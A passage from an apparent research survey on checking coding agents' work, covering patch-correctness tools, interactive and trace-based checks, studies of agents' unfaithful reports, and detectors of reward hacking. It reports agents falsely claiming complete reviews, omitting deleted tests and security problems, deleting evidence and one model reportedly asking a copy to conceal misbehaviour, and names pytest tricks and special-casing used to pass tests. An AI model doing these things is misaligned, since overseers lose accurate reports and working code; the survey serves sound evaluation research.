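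For early prediction, the model trained on the judge's scores did slightly better than the one trained on tests and used 52.7% fewer tokens during training. That saving doesn't include the work of collecting the earlier runs and writing the criteria. The result is surprising because the judge's scores often conflicted with the test results. When one run in a pair passed and the other failed, the judge scored the passing run higher only 60.9% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

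The gain may come partly from the judge's ability to find some difference between most attempts. It declined to compare 9.9% of groups, while tied test results ruled out 34.3%. Simply ignoring everything after step 40 doesn't explain the gain, because a model trained on the first 40 steps with the final test results scored 49.8%. But the criteria may also have given the model some of GPT-5.6 Sol's knowledge of how to solve the training tasks. A lead of 1.9 points is too small to show that the judge's scores are better than test results, because each of the three experiments used only 250 training tasks and the margins of error don't include variation between training runs.

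## How can finished work be checked by running it and watching?

Anyone with finished code can run it and watch what it does, even without a test suite. The hard part is deciding whether the behaviour is right. Researchers have compared the observed behaviour with the program's behaviour before the change and with a checklist of what the user asked for. They have also trained models to search for an input that makes the program fail.

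### Comparing the program before and after a patch

*Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (Xiong et al., 2017) describes PATCH-SIM, which looks for overfitted patches like the ones GenProg produced. It is based on the assumption that a correct patch changes the program's behavior on tests that used to fail but not on tests that already passed.

The tool runs each test on the program before and after the patch. Each time, it records the path, meaning the order in which the program's statements ran. It then measures the distance between the two paths, where 0 means that they are the same. The averages differed clearly between correct and incorrect patches:

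| Patches | Distance on tests that already passed | Distance on tests that used to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Incorrect | 0.25 | 0.33 |

Correct patches changed the execution paths of failing tests 9.5 times as much as those of passing tests, while for incorrect patches the ratio was only 1.3. A patch that deletes a feature would also have a low ratio, because it also changes the path of every test that used the feature properly.

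The existing tests may not reach the behaviour that a bad patch has broken, and new tests come without known correct answers. A companion method, TEST-SIM, assumes that a new test should have the same result, pass or fail, as an old test that follows nearly the same path. In the team's data, tests with similar paths did tend to have the same result.

A path leaves out the values of variables, so comparing paths does not detect the correct fix to the faulty marks function. The fix replaces `marks[1:]` with `marks`, and the same three lines run before and after it. The distance is therefore 0 on every test, although the total for [90, 80, 70] changes from 150 to 240.

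Special-casing is a bigger problem for PATCH-SIM. Suppose an agent adds a line at the top of a long function that returns True whenever the list is [90, 80, 70], the failing test's input. Tests that already passed run one extra check and then continue as before, while the failing test takes a completely different path. PATCH-SIM treats this pattern as a sign of a correct patch, so an agent that special-cases a test could easily get past it. The method suits repair systems that overfit by accident.

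The evidence for PATCH-SIM comes from 139 patches. *Validation of Automatically Generated Patches* (2019) criticises the choice of patches but considers the idea promising. *Predicting Patch Correctness Based on the Similarity of Failing Test Cases* (2021) still treats PATCH-SIM as the leading method of its kind.

Daikon, a tool that Ernst and colleagues developed in the late 1990s, infers rules about a program's normal behaviour from its past runs. It records variable values at points such as the start and end of each function, tests many possible rules against them, and keeps those that held in every run, which are called likely invariants. For the correct marks function, Daikon might report that the mean is never below 0 or above 100, and that the list always has three marks. A patch that breaks the rule about the mean is probably wrong, but one that breaks the rule about three marks may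 only have been run on a larger class, so somebody has to decide which rules matter. If the recorded runs come from the faulty version, Daikon also treats their wrong totals as normal.

### Clicking through a web page

An agent that builds a new web page has no earlier version to compare with, and many different pages could satisfy the same request. The Qwen team's interactive judge, which *The Verification Horizon* describes, therefore tries the page out:

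1. The system collects information about the page, such as its buttons and keyboard shortcuts, and turns the user's request into a checklist.
2. A language model plans all the actions in advance. For a to-do list, it might type an item, click "Add" and reload the page.
3. A program carries out the plan in a live browser. After each action, it records a screenshot, any changes to the page's structure and any error messages.
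4. Another language model scores the recording against the checklist.

The team compared this interactive judge with static judges, which look at screenshots or source code without using the page. When a static judge supplied the reward, the model learned to write longer and longer styling code and JavaScript, which raised its scores. With the interactive judge, the code's length stayed stable and the model did better on test tasks.

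The Qwen team's explanation is that the interactive judge rewards what the page does when someone uses it. If the user asked for a drop-down menu, a screenshot of the closed menu can't show whether it opens, and a static judge may treat a long block of menu code as evidence that it does. Writing more code can therefore raise the static judge's score even if the menu is broken. The interactive judge can click the menu in a browser to check whether it opens. But it also receives the source code, so writing more code may still raise the score it gives.

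A static judge can look better than it is when its scores are averaged over hundreds of pages, because averaging hides most of its errors. When the team used one to rank eight models, the ranking was close to the human one, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.91. But the judge agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons between two pages. In training, these errors affect the reward directly because it depends on the score of each page.

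The team also used the interactive judge to choose training examples. The model built four versions of each page, then trained on the judge's choices. The model's score on a benchmark with human raters rose from 78 to 84. The comparison is with the same model before this training, so it doesn't show whether another judge would have chosen equally good examples.

Planning every click in advance can make a working page lose points. For example, if a cookie notice covers the "Add" button, the remaining clicks may miss. The team accepted this because an agent that chose each click after seeing the last result would be more expensive, and its mistakes would build up.

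The judge also sees only what happens on the page, so it could miss an unused library, as the browser tests did in the web table study.

### Looking for an input that breaks the program

Anyone can check a claim that a program fails on a certain input by running the program, whereas a judge's opinion of a recording may be wrong. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model called ARBITER to produce inputs on which solutions to programming contest problems fail.

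ARBITER gets the problem statement and one program, and it can run its own code. It submits a verdict and an explanation. If the verdict is that the program is wrong, it also submits a short script that prints an input on which the program should fail. A separate system checks that the input follows the rules of the problem, runs the program on it, and compares the output with a correct solution's output. ARBITER is not given the correct solution, whereas PatchDiff needs the developers' fix to find a difference.

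In a trial run, Deng and colleagues rewarded ARBITER only for the right verdict, and the model learned to guess. About 85% of the training programs were wrong, so a model that always answered "wrong" would be right about that often without running anything. The reward rose during training, but accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed between 56% and 58%, and tool use fell from 4.9 times per program to less than once.

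The final version gives most of the reward for evidence:

| What ARBITER does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Calls a wrong program wrong | 0.05 |
| Submits a script that runs | 0.05 |
| Produces an input that follows the rules | 0.10 |
| Produces an input that makes the program fail | 0.75 |
| Names the right type of failure | 0.05 |
| Accepts a correct program | 1.00 |

Always answering "wrong" without an input now earns less than 0.1 on average. Always answering "correct" earns 0.15, because 15% of the programs are correct, so this reward still leaves an incentive to guess "correct". Suppose ARBITER has searched for a failing input and found none, and the program is correct with probability q. Accepting the program earns q on average, while rejecting it with a legal input that doesn't make it fail earns about 0.2 × (1 − q). Accepting has the higher expected reward whenever q is above about 1/6,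 so the reward favors accepting many programs that are probably wrong.

Deng and colleagues tested a penalty of 0.5 for accepting a wrong program, which raises that threshold to about 0.41. On hard problems, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 77.8% to 81.0%. But the share of correct programs the model accepted fell from 76.7% to 62.9%, and the team left the penalty out of the final version.

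ARBITER was tested on 900 programs written for the 2026 contests of the USA Computing Olympiad, a third of them correct. Its verdicts were right 87.4% of the time, up from 71.4% before training. Across this benchmark and another made up entirely of faulty programs, it found a failing input for 62.7% of the wrong programs, up from 40.6%. GPT-5.5 found one for 81.5% without any tools, so ARBITER's main advantage is its price. Its output costs about half a cent per program, compared with 29 cents for GPT-5.5.

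ARBITER also found failures in some programs that the contest's own tests had accepted. One program solved a problem about cows playing a game, then ran an unnecessary loop. The loop repeated n² times, where n was the number of cows in the largest group with the same strategy. ARBITER first ran the program on 2,000 random cases and found no wrong answers. It then found the loop in the code and tried a case in which all 200,000 cows had the same strategy. The loop needed 40 billion iterations, so the program exceeded its time limit.

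An "accepted" verdict from ARBITER is much weaker evidence than a failing input. On the hard contest problems, about one in six of the programs it accepted were wrong. It also rejected about a third of the correct programs, although the separate check can show that a rejection was wrong when the program handles ARBITER's input correctly.

Training a similar model on ordinary software would be harder, because a new feature rarely comes with a correct solution to run or an exact definition of the allowed inputs. Crashes and endless loops are easier to judge because you don't need a correct answer to recognize them, though someone still has to decide whether the input was reasonable.

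### Giving the agent a trace

Deng and colleagues also passed ARBITER's findings back to the models that had written the programs. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the models made better repairs with ARBITER's written explanation than with the script that prints the failing input. The explanation often identifies the faulty code, whereas the input proves only that a fault exists. Three experienced contest programmers checked the explanations and found that 82% of those that correctly identified a bug also located its cause.

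An agent can use a program trace to look for the cause of a problem. *DAIRA* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that does this for issues in real projects. The agent writes a script that reproduces the problem and chooses which functions and files to trace. A tool then runs the script and records each function call, return and exception. If the record is too long for the model to read, the tool prompts the agent to retry with fewer levels of calls.

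A language model turns the record into a report with a call tree, a description of what each important function does, and a summary of the run. The agent uses the report to find the fault. After writing a patch, it can trace the program again to check the change.

In one issue from SymPy, the mathematics library, a calculation with blocks of matrices crashed because a matrix of zeros had turned into the plain number 0. An agent without traces patched the file where the crash appeared, so that it turned stray zeros back into matrices. DAIRA ran three traces, each closer to the source of the 0, found that the code for adding matrices had produced it, and patched that code.

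Liu and colleagues added their method to an existing agent, SWE-agent, and removed parts of it to see which ones mattered. These are the results on SWE-bench Verified with the model DeepSeek V3.2:

| Version | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| SWE-agent alone | 65.4% |
| DAIRA's workflow without traces | 68.2% |
| DAIRA's workflow with raw traces | 65.8% |
| Tracing tool without DAIRA's workflow | 70.2% |
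| Full DAIRA | 74.2% |

The agent solved 12 fewer of the 500 issues with raw traces than with no traces, a difference that could be chance. It solved 42 more with full DAIRA than with raw traces, which is harder to explain by chance. The summary therefore seems to matter a great deal, even though the same model writes the summary and repairs the code, and has no information beyond the trace and the source code.

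The benefit varied between models. Gemini 3 Flash went from 73.6% to 79.4%, while a smaller model, Qwen-3-Coder Flash, barely improved.

DAIRA's traces also leave out what happens between a call and its return. For the faulty marks function, the trace would contain the input list and the returned answer, but not the wrong total computed in between. Leaving out these steps keeps traces of large projects short. Such traces work when a wrong value passes from one function to another, as in SymPy, but are less useful when the whole error is inside one function.

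### Can models make good use of a trace?

In theory, a trace should never make a fault harder to find. Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, express this in terms of information. Let L be the faulty line, and let I(L; x) be the number of bits that x reveals about L. The trace determines the output, and the output determines whether the test passes, so

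I(L; pass or fail) ≤ I(L; output) ≤ I(L; trace)

A pass or fail carries at most one bit. Picking out one of 32 equally likely lines takes five.

Without a trace, the model has to work out the values step by step. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, its chance of getting all 50 steps right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. With a trace, it can look the values up. But the inequality is about how much information the trace contains, and a model may still fail to find the relevant line in a long trace.

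Experiments on adding traces to a prompt have had mixed results. *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs* (Haque, Babkin and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on repairing short programs from three collections. The models were given either the program and a failing test, or both of these and the execution trace. The trace led to a clear improvement in only two of the six combinations of model and collection, both with GPT-4. On one collection, GPT-4 repaired 71.3% of the programs with traces and 66.2% without them. On another, made up of student programs, traces lowered its repair rate from 88.4% to 81.8%.

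On two of the three collections, the failed repairs had longer traces than the successful ones. Long traces may confuse the model, but programs with long traces may also be harder to repair for other reasons. Shortening the traces seemed to help, since the results were more consistent across models and collections when GPT-4 first condensed each trace. This fits what Liu and colleagues found with DAIRA.

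Adnan and Kuhn ran a stricter comparison. They used four sizes of the model Qwen2.5 and took the tasks that each model had failed to solve after five rounds of repair with ordinary error messages. The model then got six more attempts at each task. In one condition, it saw its failed program with the recorded values written next to each line. In another, it started from scratch every time and got no feedback. The table gives totals for the four models:

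| Benchmark | Unsolved tasks | Solved from scratch | Solved with one trace | Solved with all traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 1,014 | 227 | 299 | 261 |
| HumanEval | 40 | 20 | 21 | 18 |
| LiveCodeBench | 449 | 29 | 22 | 20 |

Starting from scratch solved many tasks that five rounds of repair had not. Comparing traces only with ordinary repair would have made all of that improvement look like an effect of the traces.

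Traces still helped on BigCodeBench, and they helped larger models more. The largest model solved 58 tasks with one trace and 34 from scratch, while the smallest solved 93 with one trace and 84 from scratch. Without a trace, the models submitted exactly the same program again in 28% of repair attempts on BigCodeBench, and the trace reduced this to 8%.

Traces gave no benefit on the contest problems in LiveCodeBench. Some of the tests are hidden, so the model can't get traces for them, but traces didn't help with the visible tests either. Adnan and Kuhn explain this by saying that traces help with slips, such as a wrong condition, but not with a wrong algorithm. If a model has misunderstood the problem, the trace accurately shows its program doing the wrong thing, and no single value stands out as a mistake.

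Showing the trace of one failing test worked better than showing the traces of all of them. These prompting experiments all used fairly old models. Newer models may handle long traces better, but DAIRA's result with raw traces suggests that the problem persisted at least until DeepSeek V3.2.

### What can one run establish?

However well a trace is read, a passing run proves only that the program worked on that input, though a single failing run is enough to prove the program wrong. Random testing would almost never generate an input in which 200,000 cows have the same strategy, and ARBITER found that input only because it had read the code.

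Some requirements also can't be checked by looking at runs one at a time. Schneider (2000) showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* that a monitor able to watch and stop a single run can enforce only safety properties, which forbid something that happens at a definite point in a run. "The agent never edits the protected tests" is an example. One trajectory containing such an edit shows a violation, and nothing the agent does later can undo it. "The program eventually replies" is not a safety property, because the reply could always come after the record ends.

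Clarkson and Schneider (2010), in *Hyperproperties*, dealt with requirements about how runs relate to each other. An ordinary property is a set of allowed runs, so a checker can judge each run separately. A hyperproperty is a set of allowed sets of runs, so the checker may need to compare several. For the marks function, one such requirement is that the order of the marks must not affect the answer. The faulty version breaks it:

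| Marks | Total | Mean | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 90, 90] | 180 | 60 | True |
| [90, 90, 0] | 90 | 30 | False |

The two lists contain the same marks, so at least one result must be wrong, though neither looks suspicious on its own. Comparing runs can therefore expose a fault even when nobody knows the correct answer.

Barke and Murali list requirements of both kinds for agents. One record is enough to check that an agent deletes only what it owns, but checking that its output doesn't depend on text from an untrusted source takes at least two, with that text changed between them. This comparison is harder for an agent than for the marks function because a language model can behave differently each time it runs. The changed text may not have caused a difference between two runs, so the checker has to run both versions many times.

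Recording a run can also change it, if only because recording takes time. With a slowdown like that of Wong and Chen's portable collector, a run of 0.7 seconds would miss a one-second limit. The delay can also hide faults in programs that do several things at once. If two parts of a program update the same counter, one can overwrite the other's change, but only when they reach the counter at nearly the same moment. A print statement added to find this fault can delay one part just enough to prevent it.

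Reading a value can have side effects too. To log an object, Python usually converts it to text, which runs the object's own code. That code might load data from a database that the program would otherwise never have accessed. A careful checker therefore also runs the program without the recorder and confirms that the results are the same.

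## Do agents' accounts of their work match the record?

Most people who use a coding agent read its final message and perhaps look over the changed code, but don't rerun its work or read its trajectory. The final message is a self-report, and anyone who has the trajectory or a host record can check it.

A mismatch can mean different things. Suppose an agent tries to repair the marks function but leaves the fault in place:

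| Final message | What the trajectory shows | Kind of mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| "I ran the tests and they pass" | No test run | False claim |
| "All tests pass" | The agent deleted a failing test first | Omission |
| "The test passes, so the function works" | A test on [90, 80, 100] that passed | Possibly an honest error |

The agent in the last row describes its actions accurately but draws the wrong conclusion from them. A reviewer can find the false claim and the omission from the trajectory alone, but has to examine the code to find the honest error.

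### Files that the agent never opened

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, looked for false claims that a program could check. In their benchmark, OverclaimBench, an agent must review every file in a folder, for example to find security problems in a billing service, and report how it scoped the review. All the files fit in the model's context window, so no agent had to leave any out.

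A program then searches the tool-call results of the agent and its sub-agents, and counts a file as opened if they contain at least one line that appears only in that file. This rule is generous because one line of a long file is enough. A language model compares the agent's report with the list of unopened files.

The team ran 12 models 1,140 times in total, and the agent left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the runs. These are the reports from those incomplete runs:

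| Model | Claimed a complete review | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| All 12 models | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% |

Grok 4.6 made far fewer false claims than Claude Opus 5, but it also admitted the gap less often. Whether Grok looks more honest depends on how you judge not mentioning the gap.

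The agents that claimed a complete review also missed many of the defects that the team had planted in the files:

| What the agent did | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 58.2% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 76.8% |

The agents that admitted the gap missed the most, so the false claims can't have caused the misses. Admissions were more common in a task with mathematical proofs, where the defects were especially hard to find. Whether agents reported a defect depended on what they had read. They reported it 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. A false claim does harm later, when a user who believes it has no reason to check the unopened files.

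These rates don't carry over to ordinary reviews. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding partly because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed them mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. But their rule misses some false claims, because it never counts a run that opened every file as overclaiming, even if the agent says it read everything in full. In 17.8% of those runs, the agent read less than half of the lines.

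### Real work that proves too little

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) compares 435 work reports with the trajectories that led up to them. The reports, one per session, come from a random sample of sessions in SWE-chat, a public collection that developers recorded while working with coding agents on their own projects. The study counts a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicts it or if it goes beyond what the record establishes. Skipping a test does not by itself count as unfaithful.

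By this definition, 162 of the 435 reports (37.2%) contained at least one unfaithful claim.

The team separately collected 339 claims that users challenged and the agent then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Overstated success made up 69.3% of them. In 110 claims, the agent said the work was complete when a required part was missing. In 71, it said the code would handle a situation it did not handle. In another 56, it treated a real edit or a passing check as proof of a further result. Only 13 claims misstated which actions the agent had taken or when. That count may be low because users chose which claims to challenge, and a feature that still doesn't work is easier to notice than a wrong account of an edit.

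In one session, the agent had to update a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project. The agent did a lot of real work before it reported "Done":

| Action | What it established |
|---|---|
| Merged the changes | A merged version existed |
| Ran 225 tests, which passed | The merged version passed those tests |
| Pushed the result to a new branch of the main project | The main project had a copy of the merged version |

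None of this updated the pull request, whose code came from a branch in the contributor's own copy of the project. The user saw that the pull request still showed conflicts and questioned the report. The agent tried a different branch name, but the pull request still didn't change. The agent then found that it had been pushing to the wrong copy of the project, pushed the merge to the right one, and confirmed that the conflicts were gone.

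To catch this mistake, somebody had to compare the branch the agent pushed with the branch the pull request used. An output check would have missed it, because the tests ran on the right code.

Resolving a disputed claim took a median of three more user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. The means were higher (4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes) because a few cases took much longer.

### What reports leave out

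Agents' reports also omit most of their actions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 SWE-chat sessions, which averaged about 60 tool calls each. The final message mentioned about one action in eleven. When a language model was given only that message and asked to infer how many actions of each type the agent had taken, it recovered roughly a fifth of the log.

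Summaries normally leave out most actions, since few users want a list of 60 steps. The reports also covered about the same share of the work whether or not the session later needed human correction, so a short report is not in itself a warning sign.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports describe what the agent had planned instead of what it did. They sorted the steps in each plan, log and report into types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and calculated

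score = C(report, plan) − C(report, log)

where C is the largest share of the report's steps that also appear, in the same order, in the other record. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file, edits it twice and never runs the tests, but reports that it read, edited and tested. All three reported steps are in the plan and two are in the log, so the score is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

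A positive score means that the report is closer to the plan. Reports were not generally closer to the plan, but the score rose as agents departed further from their plans. The comparison uses only types of action, so this doesn't show that the reports were false. The researchers also tried to count false claims using a language model as the judge, but they drew no conclusions because it accepted 37 of 63 claims that a human reader of the same logs had rejected.

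An omission matters more when the user would want to know the missing fact. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave agents routine data tasks in workspaces that contained planted, untrusted code. A monitor outside the agent's environment logged every file change. The untrusted code ran in 62 of 90 trials, and in 49 of those 62 the agent's final report did not mention the security problem. Three reports denied that the code had run, including one from a trial in which the logs recorded 19 executions.

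In 10 of the 62 trials, the agent also deleted or overwrote the file the code had left behind. Someone inspecting only the finished workspace could have concluded that nothing had happened, but the monitor's log still contained the earlier versions.

### When the agent is simply wrong

An agent can accurately report that its tests pass even when its code is broken. *FeatureArc* (2026) tests agents on software that grows in stages, with hidden tests at each stage. When a stage ended with the agent's own tests passing, the work passed the hidden tests only 52.7% of the time. Agents that tested every stated requirement did better than those that tested only some (54.9% against 42.1%). After a failed stage, the figure fell to 24.5%, and agents rarely noticed that they were building on faulty code.

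The gap was even larger in *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), where coding agents had to build other agents from a written description. The builder could test each new agent on two example cases, while six others stayed hidden. Builds that scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. A builder that reported success after scoring that well on the examples may have had no reason to doubt that it had succeeded.

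But this does not excuse all the wrong reports in *AgentSWE*. Wang and colleagues found that builders, and the agents they delivered, also claimed to have completed work when their own records contradicted this. In the web table study, GPT-5.5 similarly listed reusable parts in its final message although it had built no library.

Wrong claims can do more damage when a system acts on them automatically. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026), an agent edited a sign-up website to attract more users. A simulator that the agent could not access calculated how many people would sign up after each change. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but sign-ups did not rise in 56% of them.

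In one of the runs, the system kept every change that the agent claimed was an improvement:

| Change | Sign-ups before | Sign-ups after |
|---|---|---|
| Removed two early steps | 33 | 47 |
| Wrote a new headline and a clear sign-up prompt | 47 | 95 |
| Removed a verification step | 95 | 104 |
| Added evidence of popularity above the prompt | 104 | 98 |
| Put an email field on the landing page | 98 | 97 |
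| Added a named testimonial | 97 | 91 |

These were mostly bad predictions, not false reports. The agent made the changes it described but couldn't measure their effect before describing them. An agent told to increase sign-ups is also unlikely to describe its own change as harmful.

The experiment is more informative about who should decide which changes to keep. Park and Choi compared three arrangements, with three runs of six cycles each:

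| Who decided | Average sign-ups at best | Average sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that read the files and changes | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator's count | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The stronger model rejected some harmful changes but also 37.5% of the helpful ones. On a second task, where success depended on requirements it could check in the files, it made no such mistakes. When the agent judged itself on that task, half of the changes it accepted achieved nothing.

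The design favors the simulator's count, because a system that keeps only changes that raise the count can never lower it. The study is also a small pilot with one agent model and simulated users. Still, it suggests that a better judge is of limited help when nothing the judge can read contains the evidence of success.

### Why the rates differ so much

The lowest rates come from Transluce, an organisation that studies AI systems. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used a language model to look for overselling, where an agent presents its work as more complete or better tested than the trajectory supports. Across about 8,600 real sessions, the study found severe overselling in 1.8% of those from SWE-chat and 0.1% of those from Transluce's own use of coding agents.

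| Study | What it examined | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | 774 incomplete file reviews | False claim of a complete review | 52.8% |
| Smyth and colleagues | The same reviews | False claim or silence | 80.4% |
| Yang, He and colleagues | 435 real reports | At least one false or unsupported claim | 37.2% |
| Zhang | 4,788 real sessions | Severe overselling | 1.8% |
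| Yang, Lu and colleagues | 62 trials in which untrusted code ran | Silence about the security problem | 79% |
| Yang, Lu and colleagues | The same trials | Denial that the code ran | 5% |

The 37.2% and the 1.8% both come from SWE-chat, so differences in users or tasks probably don't explain much of the gap. The threshold for severity probably explains most of it. Zhang counted a session as severe only if the behaviour was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences, such as pushing unreviewed code straight into production. The mistaken "Done" about the pull request is an unfaithful claim, but it probably wouldn't count as severe.

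The rates also depend on which cases are counted. Smyth and colleagues' 52.8% rate of false claims of a complete review covers only runs in which the agent had left files unopened. Across all 1,140 runs, the rate is 35.9%. The untrusted-code trials also include only cases with something to disclose, whereas the SWE-chat samples include many sessions in which the work went well.

Some of the difference may come from how well each method detects false claims. When Yang, He and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims in a report, it found 59.7% of those human annotators had identified. When the team had it check each claim against the record, guided by their list of common problems, it found 87.0%. Zhang's team made its judge cautious about calling a case severe, which reduces false alarms but may also lower the rate.

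Human judgments can change as well. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of how coding agents follow a rules file, checked 15 reports that seemed to claim too much and confirmed that 13 did. One of the two rejected cases had passed the first check, but on a later reading the author noticed that the agent had opened its message by saying it had not implemented the functions.

### Do agents know that their reports are wrong?

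A false claim doesn't prove that an agent meant to deceive, and OverclaimBench deliberately leaves intent out of its definition. The agent had the information in its tool results, but a model can lose track of what it has read during a long run. It may also rely on what a sub-agent reported. In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues required agents to use sub-agents for much of the review. More runs then covered every file, but in 50.3% of the incomplete runs, the agent still claimed a complete review.

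An agent's written reasoning can be better evidence of what it knew. In one of Zhang's cases, an agent had to update a set of tests and deleted one that it couldn't get to work. In its reasoning, the agent mentioned the deleted test, then said that most of the core functionality was intact. Its report then left out the deletion and marked the conversion of the tests as complete. The agent may have considered the test unimportant, so this is stronger evidence that it knew about the deletion than that it meant to deceive.

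The untrusted-code trials give a rough idea of how often omissions follow some sign of awareness. In 25 of the 62 trials in which the code ran, the agent wrote nothing beforehand to suggest it had noticed anything unusual. Since 49 reports were silent, at least 24 of them came from agents that had shown some awareness, such as by noting a side effect of the code or voicing suspicion.

Attempts to hide evidence point more directly to intent than an unopened file does, because they are harder to explain as forgetfulness. METR reports, for example, that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal misbehaviour.

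Training could also produce false reports without any plan to deceive. If a grader sees only the final message, a confident claim of success may score higher than an admission that some files remain unread. Smyth and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it. They note that OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. OpenAI then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded the model for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench were released after that change, but in 93.6% of their incomplete runs they still claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap.

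## Which checks catch cheating that passes the tests?

Agents often leave shortcuts out of their reports, so evaluators look for cheating in other ways. They run tests the agent never saw, check whether test files changed, apply fixed rules to a host record, or ask a language model to read the code, the trajectory or the report. How well each check works depends on what the evaluator counts as cheating.

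### Three ways to count a cheat

*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) counts a run as reward hacking if the agent hardcodes an answer (writes it into the code instead of computing it) or changes the test files, even if the submitted code is correct.

Whether to count test-file changes as hacking when the submitted code is correct has a large effect on the total. Gomez ran eight models on nine contest problems with defective tests, most of which reject some valid answers. In the four main conditions, 193 of 1,440 runs counted as hacking. In 70 of those, the agent changed a test file but submitted correct code, so an evaluator who cared only about wrong code would exclude them.

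*FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) defines a hack as effective if it could plausibly have changed the reward. If an agent weakens a test but the harness restores the original before grading, the hack is present but not effective. If the harness keeps the weakened test, the hack is effective, even if it didn't change the reward in that run.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, look for a confirmed effect by grading each program twice. Their weak evaluator uses pytest, a common testing tool for Python, which also loads files that the agent supplies. An agent can exploit this in three known ways:

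- end the test process early with the exit code for success, before pytest records a failure
- return an object that Python treats as equal to any expected answer
- add a configuration file that makes pytest report failed tests as passed

The strict evaluator calls the function directly, without pytest, and compares its answers with the expected ones as text. None of the three tricks works there. A submission is a confirmed hack if

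(the code contains a known trick) and (it passes the weak evaluator) and (it fails the strict one)

No single condition is enough, because the trick might never run, the program might be correct without it, or the program might fail the strict evaluator for an unrelated reason. Hu and colleagues read 400 submissions that met all three conditions and judged every one to be a real hack. False alarms are therefore rare, at least for the two tricks in that sample, but the manual review doesn't show how many hacks the rule misses.

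The rule does miss special-casing. Both evaluators use the same test inputs, so a function that special-cases them passes both. Here is how the three definitions apply to attempts at the marks function:

| What the agent does | Act | Possible effect | Confirmed by Hu and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakens a test that the harness restores, submits correct code | Yes | No | No |
| Weakens a test that the harness keeps, submits correct code | Yes | Yes | No |
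| Submits the faulty function and ends the tests early | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Special-cases [90, 80, 70] | Yes | Yes | No |

An evaluator could confirm the effect of special-casing by deleting the special case and rerunning the tests, much as Ma and colleagues disabled library code to see whether the demo page relied on it.

### Held-out tests and file checks

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, compared three detectors on the same runs. They gave agents 154 hard contest problems, each in a folder with a test script and test cases that the agent could read and edit. They held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to a maximum of ten. The detectors were:

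- held-out tests, which flag code that passes the visible tests but fails any of the others
- a file check, which flags any change to the test files
- a language model that reads the problem and the final code

A person reviewed the flagged runs. The agents were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The agents made 435 attempts at the 145 problems with sound tests, and the held-out tests flagged nine. Two of the nine contained hardcoded answers, and three used a shortcut that works only for some inputs. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

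Each of those four honest attempts failed only one held-out test, so allowing one failure would keep them from being flagged. It would also miss some cheating, because agents often combine a general algorithm with hardcoded answers, and these hybrids can pass many of the held-out tests.

Three of Claude Code's shortcuts passed all the tests, including the held-out ones. A typical shortcut solves small inputs properly and returns 0 for large ones, because 0 is usually the right answer. The held-out tests come from the same collection as the visible ones, so a pattern in one set is likely to appear in the other. A shortcut that fails on 5% of inputs from this collection would pass ten held-out tests about 60% of the time.

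No solution with hardcoded answers passed all the tests on these problems. Held-out tests are therefore a reasonable low-effort filter for hardcoding, but they are poor at catching shortcuts that usually give the right answer.

The file check flagged only Gemini, and only in runs where its code was correct. Gemini usually deleted the test script after passing, apparently as cleanup. In one run it removed the time limit from the script, but its code also passed the original script. A file check would find more real cheating on ImpossibleBench, where some models cheated mainly by editing tests. The check can't detect hardcoding in the solution, because the test files stay the same.

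### Language models as reviewers

The language models did better. On problems with sound tests, GPT-4.1 and a version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors in judging the code from Codex and Claude Code, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm.

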